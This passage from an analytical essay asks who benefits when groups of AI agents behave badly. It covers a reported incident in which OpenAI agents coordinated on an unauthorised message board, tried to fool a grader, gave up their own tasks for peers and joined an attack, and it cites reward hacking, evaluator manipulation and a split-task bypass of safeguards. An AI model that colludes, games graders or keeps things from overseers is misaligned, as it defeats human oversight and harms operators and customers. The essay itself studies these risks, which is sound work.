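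If anything, the incident shortened the model's time in use. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it on 25 July. An explanation based on the survival of the model's line would have to count these agents' most cooperative week on record as a failure.

### Did OpenAI gain?

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software in the specified way, and it can't learn that from agents that spend days trying to fool a grader. In its summary of the incident, it describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The company also had to rebuild parts of its systems and stop running the test. Responders had noticed the improvised board on 27 June and advised that the test didn't need to stop. They seem to have misjudged the board's importance, and there is no sign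 that they left it running because it was useful.

OpenAI could still be the beneficiary of the disposition that led to the experiments. Customers who give agents long projects want them to persist when they get stuck and to work well with other agents. Suppose OpenAI kept a training method because it produced such agents, but the method also made them willing to give up their scores for strangers on an unauthorised board. OpenAI's gain from useful teamwork would then help to explain why the disposition exists, even though the company lost heavily from its effects in July. Similarly, the software firm copied its best coder and got lax reviewing as well.

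Training is the obvious outside selector, and the feedback path is documented for one part of the behaviour. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a reward, so training made such behaviour more likely. The gain in this path was the agent's own score. Cheating of this kind became more common during the training runs that led to the models in the incident.

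The same report says that the research model was trained while agents had an unintended message board and internet access, both dating from May. An agent that found a useful file through the board could have earned a higher score, and training would then have reinforced reading the board and asking for help. It is harder to see how scoring each agent separately would reinforce answering another agent's request, let alone giving up one's own task. Some training methods compare each run with other runs of the same task, and under those methods an agent that helped a duplicate of itself would lower its own relative score.

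### Could cooperative training teach an agent to give up reward?

After METR published its report, an online commenter suggested that the agents had learned self-sacrifice from cooperative training, in which several runs of a model work together and are rewarded for their combined results.

Suppose five agents each have a 20 percent chance of solving their task, so the expected number of successes is one. One agent abandons its task to run an experiment, and the result raises the others' chances to 40 percent. The expected number of successes rises to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. If each agent is rewarded only for its own answer, the experimenter's expected reward falls from 0.2 to 0, and training makes the experiment less likely. If every agent receives the team's total, the experimenter's expected reward rises from 1 to 1.6, and training makes the experiment more likely. If the others' chances had risen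 only to 22 percent, the expected total would have fallen to 0.88, and training on the shared reward would have made the experiment less likely.

ExploitGym had no shared reward. On this hypothesis, the agents carried over a habit that had earned reward in training, much as the coding model in an earlier example kept writing clear comments when it joined a team. The beneficiaries would be the teams in those training runs, because their higher scores reinforced the habit. The agents on the message board would at most be gainers.

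Some evidence supports this. An OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took requests on the board as instructions. OpenAI has confirmed that it trains systems in which agents communicate about a shared task, and it believes that unauthorised collaboration began as a generalisation from that training. It has also used shared rewards before, when it trained five agents to play the video game Dota 2. A setting called "team spirit" controlled how much each agent's reward depended on the team's average.

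None of this shows that the research model received shared rewards. Agents trained to exchange messages can be scored in several ways, and the people debating the hypothesis did not know which one OpenAI had used. The contributor who proposed it also acknowledged that ordinary teams of subordinate agents wouldn't be enough. If one agent coordinates the work and only its final answer counts, the subordinates have no scores of their own and can't learn to give them up. In experiments published in August, Anthropic reportedly found that groups of its own agents cooperated much less smoothly. This suggests that the behaviour doesn't automatically follow from greater ability, but the companies' models differ in many other ways.

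### Kin, groups and copies

The hypothesis began as an analogy with kin selection, in which a gene spreads by causing its bearer to help relatives that are likely to carry it too. An animal that dies saving four siblings, each with an even chance of carrying the gene, saves two copies on average and loses one. Another contributor thought group selection was the closer comparison, because all members of a team would get the same reward, but doubted that companies trained models this way. Companies usually reward a model for reaching a correct answer, and the model doesn't compete against other versions of itself.

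Training responds to rewards, not to the number of copies helped. The kin analogy is therefore misleading where it implies, by the arithmetic used for siblings, that each run of a model should be willing to give itself up for any two others. Finding out whether the reward was shared matters more than choosing between "kin" and "group" selection.

A third contributor argued that cooperation could arise without shared rewards, because agents that all accept a small loss to help one another would do better on average than agents that each look after only themselves. That may be true, but it explains cooperation only if the helpers themselves receive help in return, or if some process keeps or discards whole groups. An agent that permanently ends its own run is the least likely to receive help in return, and nobody has described a process at OpenAI that selects among whole groups.

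Copies might also cooperate because they expect to reason alike. An agent that believes its copies will decide as it does may help because it would prefer that they all help. That would explain the choice by its anticipated effect and require no special training. This explanation fits less well with agents on two different models working together, although the report doesn't say whether the volunteers knew or cared which model the others ran on.

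### Obedience and loyalty

One objector to the shared-reward hypothesis suggested that agents may just have learned to follow instructions they encounter while working. A subordinate agent often doesn't need to know why its part of a job matters. If it earns reward when the coordinating agent succeeds, it can do well by doing whatever the coordinator asks. An agent trained this way might damage its own task because it read an instruction to do so, without any habit of weighing the group's interests. Other animals can exploit ants in a similar way, through responses that normally serve the ants' own colony, such as following scent trails or rearing brood. Ants captured by slave-making species, for example, rear their captors' brood.

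The transcripts contain evidence for both views. Recruiters, explicit orders to go ahead, and reminders of earlier promises all fit obedience. So does an episode in which an agent asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner and complied when another agent vetoed the idea as improper. But the first agents to try collecting information after submission did so without orders, and some wrote that it would help others and not themselves. That fits a learned concern for the group's results better, although another agent had suggested the idea.

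Some readers concluded, more alarmingly, that the agents had chosen loyalty to other AI systems over humans, mainly because no agent told a human what was going on. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six real cases in which an agent considered telling a human. Some of those agents decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. Most of the agents don't seem to have made a choice between AI systems and people. Loyal agents would also have had reason to hide one another's activities from humans, but METR found only rare and weak signs of this, though it acknowledged that its searches could have missed stronger ones.

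The agents' stated reasons for joining the attack are no better evidence of loyalty. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier found an interest in the grading in 97 and a wish to help peers or the collective in 21. An agent could have several motives, and nobody checked the labels carefully. The labels also concern the attack, which an agent could join in the hope of passing its own task, so they don't measure how common the wish to help was among agents in the risky experiments.

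Another critic of the loyalty reading thinks the agents had no firm boundary between themselves and others. Training adjusts a model to produce text that leads to success, and different runs of the model contribute that text. A run might therefore treat a message from another agent as part of its own work. The agents often wrote "we" and "our" when they meant themselves, which gives this view some support. But many clearly distinguished their own interests from the board's. One noted that a signal it was setting up would help the board but not itself, and the reluctant recruit hesitated because it would lose its own budget.

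Cotra had expected to find agents stealing answers and was surprised by what she calls "peer altruism". Agents pressed one another to accept sacrifices, in a way she found very human, and often helped when their own tasks stood to gain nothing. The term fits the behaviour because, in biology, an act can be called altruistic if it costs the actor and benefits others, whatever the motive. The agents may therefore have acted because of shared rewards, obedience or a mistaken belief that they had nothing to lose. As with the experiments in which models protected other models from shutdown, we can describe the behaviour this way without knowing its cause.

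An agent's written reasoning is evidence of what it expected to happen. The phrase "Sacrifice rational" suggests that the agent had weighed losses against benefits, and it makes a purely accidental crash unlikely. It doesn't explain why this model makes such comparisons the way it does, or why they include the collective's benefit. An agent wouldn't remember its training, and might write the same words whether training had rewarded team results, obedience or imitation of people who write nobly about sacrifice.

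### Records and reruns that could settle it

The easiest test would use transcripts OpenAI already has and need no new runs. Somebody could take every agent that was asked to risk its task and check whether those that expected disqualification agreed more often than those that didn't. The comparison should include only agents that were asked. Recruiters approached agents with poor prospects, so a simple count of volunteers would overstate how much those prospects influenced agents' decisions to volunteer.

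Reruns in a properly isolated copy of the test could separate the other explanations, because each predicts a different change in the agents' behaviour.

| Explanation | Agents should volunteer less often if... | Training records that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| They had little to lose | they believe they can still pass | None needed |
| Shared rewards in training | the result would help very few others | Runs received a team's combined reward, and volunteering rose afterwards |
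| Learned obedience | nobody asks them to | Subordinate agents earned reward by carrying out a coordinator's requests |
| Loyalty to AI systems | the result would help people instead | Willingness to help AI agents grew during training, but willingness to help people did not |
| Expecting copies to reason alike | the others run on a different model | None needed |

The second and third explanations are the easiest to confuse, because a coordinator's request usually comes with a claim that many others will benefit. An experimenter could separate them by ordering some agents to take a risk that could help only one other agent, and telling others, without asking them to take it, that the same risk could help hundreds. More than one explanation could be right, and different agents may have volunteered for different reasons.

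Sol is available for such tests, but it supplied only about one in twenty of the agents. To test the rest, OpenAI would have to unlock the research model and isolate it much better than it did in July. Earlier saved versions of the model would be even more informative. If versions from before cooperative training rarely volunteered and later ones often did, that training would be the most likely cause. To test this directly, OpenAI could continue training two copies of one early version on the same cooperative tasks, rewarding one copy's runs individually and the other's by the team's total. If only the copy rewarded by the team's total learned to risk its own score, the team reward would be part of the cause. Whether OpenAI's own gain also helped maintain the disposition would depend on why the company chose that reward, and on whether it would have changed the method if the resulting agents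 had been less useful to its customers.

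## How naming the wrong beneficiary distorts a risk assessment

Someone assessing the risk from a group of AI agents has to estimate how much harm a pattern does, how long it will last and what would stop it. The last two depend on what keeps the pattern going. An assessor who names the wrong beneficiary can therefore measure the harm correctly and still expect the pattern to end sooner than it will, or recommend a remedy that leaves the cause in place.

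### Whose interests the classifications count

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts failures by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether we want them to cooperate. Agents that share a goal but fail to work together have miscoordinated. Agents with different goals are in conflict if some of them could do better without any of the others doing worse. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, usually secret and "at the expense of one or more other parties".

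Knowing the agents' objectives isn't enough to identify who bears the loss. In a small experiment from the same work, the researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. This counts as miscoordination because both models had the same aim. On a real road, the patient in the ambulance, who isn't one of the agents, would bear the main loss.

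People can also disagree about whether cooperation is desirable. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) summarises collusion as cooperation "in ways undesirable to humans". But some humans benefit from collusion, such as landlords who earn more from coordinated rents, so an assessor has to say which humans lose.

The choice of category affects the forecast. The software firm's agents habitually approve patches after a glance, which looks like miscoordination if they are all trying to produce good code, but like collusion if patch writers and reviewers are trading approvals at the firm's expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says that miscoordination should decline as models get better at communicating and predicting one another, but that greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse. The firm could therefore wait for a better model if the problem is miscoordination,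 but a better model might make collusion worse. To tell which problem the firm has, an assessor needs to know what reviewers gain by approving, which may have little to do with the aim the firm gave them.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, discuss a team much like the firm's, with one agent that plans, one that writes code and one that reviews it. They say that such agents "exist solely to serve the collective goal (developing code)" and so don't form a society. By their definition, each agent in a society can pursue its own objective even when it conflicts with the system's. The distinction is reasonable, but job titles don't show whether a team is a society in this sense. For example, a reviewer whose score rises with every approval can keep raising its score while the code gets worse.

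Their definition also lets an agent pursue "its own specific interests (or those of its user)", as though the two were interchangeable. A shopping agent that earns a higher score for finishing quickly may buy its user the wrong coat.

The company that runs the platform also has interests. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that agents can find it hard to advance the platform's goal and serve their users at the same time. Yet they leave most of the remedies to the platform, such as limits on how much of a scarce resource one agent can take, penalties for misinformation and audits of whole groups. They also suggest that a platform whose agents trust one another's recommendations could increase sales by displaying more reviews written by agents. Such a platform has a reason to tolerate misleading reviews that sell things. It may still ban them, as they propose, but an assessor shouldn't assume it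 will.

Campedelli objects that much of the literature on AI and crime treats AI as a tool, "with humans as the central orchestrators and beneficiaries". He distinguishes two ways groups of agents can come to break rules. People may build the agents for an illicit purpose, for example one agent to find victims, another to win their trust and a third to empty their accounts. Or the behaviour may emerge from interactions that nobody planned, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high.

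This classifies behaviour by origin, and planned and unplanned behaviour can have the same beneficiary. A seller profits from high prices whether or not it planned them. Campedelli describes human responsibility for unplanned behaviour as indirect or diffuse, which seems right for the first month. If the seller then discovers why its profits have risen and renews the software for that reason, the behaviour is still unplanned in origin, but the seller is now maintaining it deliberately.

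### Four ways to get the beneficiary wrong

An assessor who assumes that a pattern benefits the collective, the old assumption of functional unity, can easily go on to attribute a goal to the collective and expect it to defend that goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* takes this possibility seriously, suggesting that agents which come to rely on one another might act together to preserve the group even if none of them would act to preserve itself. It also calls the subject speculative and, as of 2025, reports no known collective agency among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 make the idea harder to dismiss because they thought of themselves as a collective. But even those that risked their own scores may not have benefited the group.

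One of the report's examples shows how a group goal can be unnecessary. In it, moderation bots on a social network gradually shift users' political views, although each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted content. To check whether the bots together have a political goal, suppose users lose interest in politics and start arguing about football. Bots with a political goal would keep pushing politics at some cost to engagement, while bots that only seek engagement would switch to football. If the bots switch, treating the group as one agent with a political goal gives the wrong prediction, and so fails the test that Jørgensen and colleagues set for attributing goals to groups.

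An assessor may also make the opposite error and assume that whatever agents do at work must be good for the organisation that runs them. Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, writes that organisations are starting to deploy agents for the prospect of efficient, low-cost automation. An assessor who starts from that expectation may read signs of failure as signs of success. In Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness*, several similar agents check a piece of work and all make the same mistake, and their agreement looks to the operator like "the system working exactly as intended".

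Scores can mislead an operator as well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on 120 invented documents about tricks for manipulating language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When it believed another model would score the reviews, it tried a trick in 4 percent of cases, and got a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried a trick when it believed people would score them. An operator who looked only at the average score would see an enormous improvement.

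Operators don't necessarily benefit from the combined effect of behaviour they designed. Lee and colleagues attribute the patterns produced by trading programs with fixed strategies to the firms that wrote the strategies. In 2010, such programs contributed to a sudden stock market crash of about $1 trillion, one of Campedelli's examples of harm from interacting systems. Each firm had presumably chosen its program to make money, but that is no reason to think the crash benefited them.

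Examining agents one at a time avoids both assumptions, but it can miss losses that appear only when their work is combined. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which Jones and colleagues tried to get language models to write code with security holes. A capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them each succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, so a separate safety report on each would have looked reassuring. But when the researchers gave the difficult but harmless parts to the capable model and the rest to the weaker one, the pair succeeded 43 percent of the time.

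The harm can also build up in small steps. In another of the report's experiments, a model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the researchers tested how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth version. Readers at the end of such a chain can get a poor account of the news even if no single rewrite is very bad.

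An assessor can get all of these losses right and still overlook the selector. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that choices by developers, consumers and regulators influence which models people use, copy or ban. If developers keep the agents that do best relative to their rivals, for example, an agent can gain by making its rivals do worse. Removing the most spiteful agents won't help for long if developers choose their successors by the same comparison.

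But the selector isn't the only cause. The report also describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a cooperation game and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude models cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. GPT-4 models began at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini models were often below 60 percent. All three faced the same kind of selection, so the difference probably came from the models. An operator might reduce a harmful behavior by changing the model, but would need to check whether the improvement lasted under the same selection rule.

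### Quick approval, assessed four times

Suppose the software firm's thirty agents complete 4,800 reviews a month. Approving patches after a glance saves the firm $20,000 a month but lets through 12 extra faulty patches. Each faulty patch costs the firm $3,000 to repair and its customers $5,000. The firm loses a net $16,000 a month, and its customers lose $60,000.

Suppose also that the firm's scoring keeps the habit going. Each agent gets a point for every review it completes. Every week the firm replaces the lowest scorer with a fresh copy of the model and gives the copy the top scorer's notes. Another department pays for repairs, so the agents' manager sees only the savings. The table shows what four assessors might conclude if each made one of the mistakes.

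| What the assessor assumes | How long the habit should last | Estimated severity | Recommended remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is good for the team | As long as it raises the team's output, and the team will resist attempts to end it | High, because the team has a goal of its own | Split up the team and restrict its messages |
| It is good for the firm | Until it costs the firm money | None, because the firm saves $20,000 a month | Leave it alone |
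| Only individual agents matter | As long as it raises reviewers' scores | Low, at one extra fault in 400 reviews | Correct the most careless reviewers |
| The agents are the cause, whatever selects them | Until the firm removes those agents | $76,000 a month | Replace the agents and erase their notes |

An assessor who worries about the team will probably search its messages for a plan to protect quick approval. If the search finds nothing, the assessor may conclude that the agents have hidden the plan well. Splitting up the team won't end quick approval, because an agent on a new team still gets a point for each review.

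The habit is already losing money, so an assessor who assumes that the firm benefits is wrong to expect losses to end it. Moving the repair bills to the manager's budget would help, and might be enough to make the manager act. But the manager would still not count the customers' $60,000 unless customers complained or took their business elsewhere.

The assessor who examines individual agents has identified the right beneficiary, because reviewers gain points by approving quickly and those points help to keep the habit going. But the assessor misjudges how severe the problem is. On average, each agent lets through one extra faulty patch every two and a half months, so a two-week test of one reviewer would probably find nothing wrong. Correcting the few reviewers with the worst records wouldn't achieve much, since nearly all reviewers behave the same way and some of those few have just been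 unlucky.

The last assessor has measured the harm correctly and recommends a thorough clean-up, which would work for a while. Then some new agent would review a little faster than the others, score highest and pass on its notes. Similarly, erasing the old messages before the Hugging Face attack didn't stop OpenAI's agents from messaging one another.

A better remedy would change what the firm rewards, though a small change might not be enough. Suppose a reviewer can do ten quick reviews in the time that one careful review takes. The quick reviews earn ten points instead of one, and let through an average of 10/400 = 0.025 extra faulty patches. If the firm deducts *P* points for each fault, careful reviewing scores better only when

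10 − 0.025*P* < 1, or *P* > 360.

Even a 50-point penalty would leave quick approval the better choice by a wide margin. If the firm can trace only half the faults to a reviewer, the penalty has to exceed 720 points. The firm could instead reward reviewers for each fault they report, but then they could gain by reporting faults that don't exist. Under either rule, the firm should keep measuring what customers lose, because the agents' scores may improve before the software does.

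### Harm without a particular culprit

Looking for a single beneficiary may sometimes be the wrong approach. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes processes that tend to continue whichever agents carry out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The people at the front may change places with the people at the back, and someone who wanders off will usually catch up. If you want to keep one person away from the restaurant, it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else.

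Critch's main example is an imagined future economy. Companies buy software that automates management, and those that don't buy it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and work too fast for governments to follow. People get cheap goods for years, but gradually lose the ability to control or stop the companies, which eventually use up resources that humans need to survive. He then tells the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves to keep up, and both versions end the same way.

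Critch attributes this to competitive pressure, which acts as a control loop by removing slower producers, whoever they are. One could respond by making sure every AI system strongly prefers human survival, or by reducing the pressure and introducing more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary. He also advises against treating the process itself as an agent, so his argument doesn't depend on inventing a group goal.

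Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that such processes make more sense in terms of roles, such as producer and consumer, than particular firms. An analyst would first look at whether the market has monopolies, unions and effective regulators, and then at what any one company decided.

The argument is convincing as a warning against looking for one guilty company, since another would take its place if it closed. Listing who gains could also badly mislead an assessor. Consumers gain from cheap goods for most of the story, and Critch suggests that this would make harm hard to prove in court, because competition law uses a consumer welfare standard. An assessor working in those years might have named consumers as the beneficiaries and found little to worry about.

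But a process can have a beneficiary without depending on any particular one. In Critch's economy, whichever company automates fastest wins business from its rivals, and that gain pays for more automation. The beneficiary is whichever company is currently fastest. Identifying it this way shows what to change, because the pressure to automate should weaken if speed stops winning business. It also explains why reforming one company wouldn't be enough.

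Someone might object that competition can't fully explain the story. A company that faithfully served its shareholders would automate and trade like the rest, but it wouldn't destroy the air those shareholders breathe. Particular companies must therefore stop serving their owners at some point, which is a failure of those companies as well as the market. The story does allow for this, since the companies' software pursues objectives that nobody fully understands. But even faithful companies could do great damage if each company's owners kept all the profit from using up a shared resource and bore only a small part of the loss.

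The software firm could face a milder version of this problem. Suppose its clients always hire whichever supplier delivers soonest. If the firm makes its reviewers careful, it will lose contracts to a competitor whose agents still approve patches at a glance. The new scoring rule would fix the habit at one firm, but the clients would get much the same software from another. To reduce the harm across the market, clients could write contracts that charge suppliers for faults, or suppliers could agree on a minimum standard of review.

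### Does the assessor need more than the size of the harm?

A practical person might say that the assessor doesn't need to know who benefits, and for past damage this is correct. Quick approval cost the firm and its customers $76,000 last month, whether the reviewers, the team or nobody gained from it. Customers who want compensation need to show what they lost, and a company deciding how much to repair needs a list of faults.

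Benefiting from an outcome doesn't make someone legally responsible for it either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that liability often depends on whether somebody failed to take reasonable care, which can be hard to establish when neither the developer nor the user could have expected the harm. The reviewers may benefit from quick approval, but a court is more likely to ask what the firm knew and when.

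Most risk assessments are about the future, though, so they depend on how long the habit will last as well as on the monthly figure. Suppose the firm's own profit kept the habit going and its managers compared savings with repair bills every three months. The habit would then last at most another three months and cost no more than $228,000. If the reviewers' scores keep it going and nobody changes the scoring for two years, the cost is $1,824,000, eight times as much for the same monthly harm.

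Past experience is a sensible place to start when estimating how long a habit will last, and often a better guide than a confident story about who benefits. If similar habits at other firms have usually lasted a year, the assessor can assume a year without knowing why. That assumption becomes unreliable once the firm introduces a new scoring rule or a new model, or loses its largest client, because the assessor then has to know whether the change affects whatever was keeping the habit in place.

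Some remedies work even if the assessor doesn't know who benefits from quick approval. The firm could automatically test every patch and block those that fail, which would reduce the harm. But if reviewers still earn points only for finishing, they have no reason to look for faults that the test can't detect. The firm would then depend on the quality of the test, and an assessor who understood the scoring would know to check the test.

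People also shouldn't wait for an explanation when the possible harm is sudden and irreversible. In another of Critch's stories, two countries set up systems that retaliate automatically against an attack, and one malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. After that, it hardly matters how long the arrangement would otherwise have lasted. Similarly, if one faulty patch could shut down a hospital, the firm should stop its agents before it investigates. It will need to know what kept quick approval going when it decides whether to restart them under the same scoring rule.
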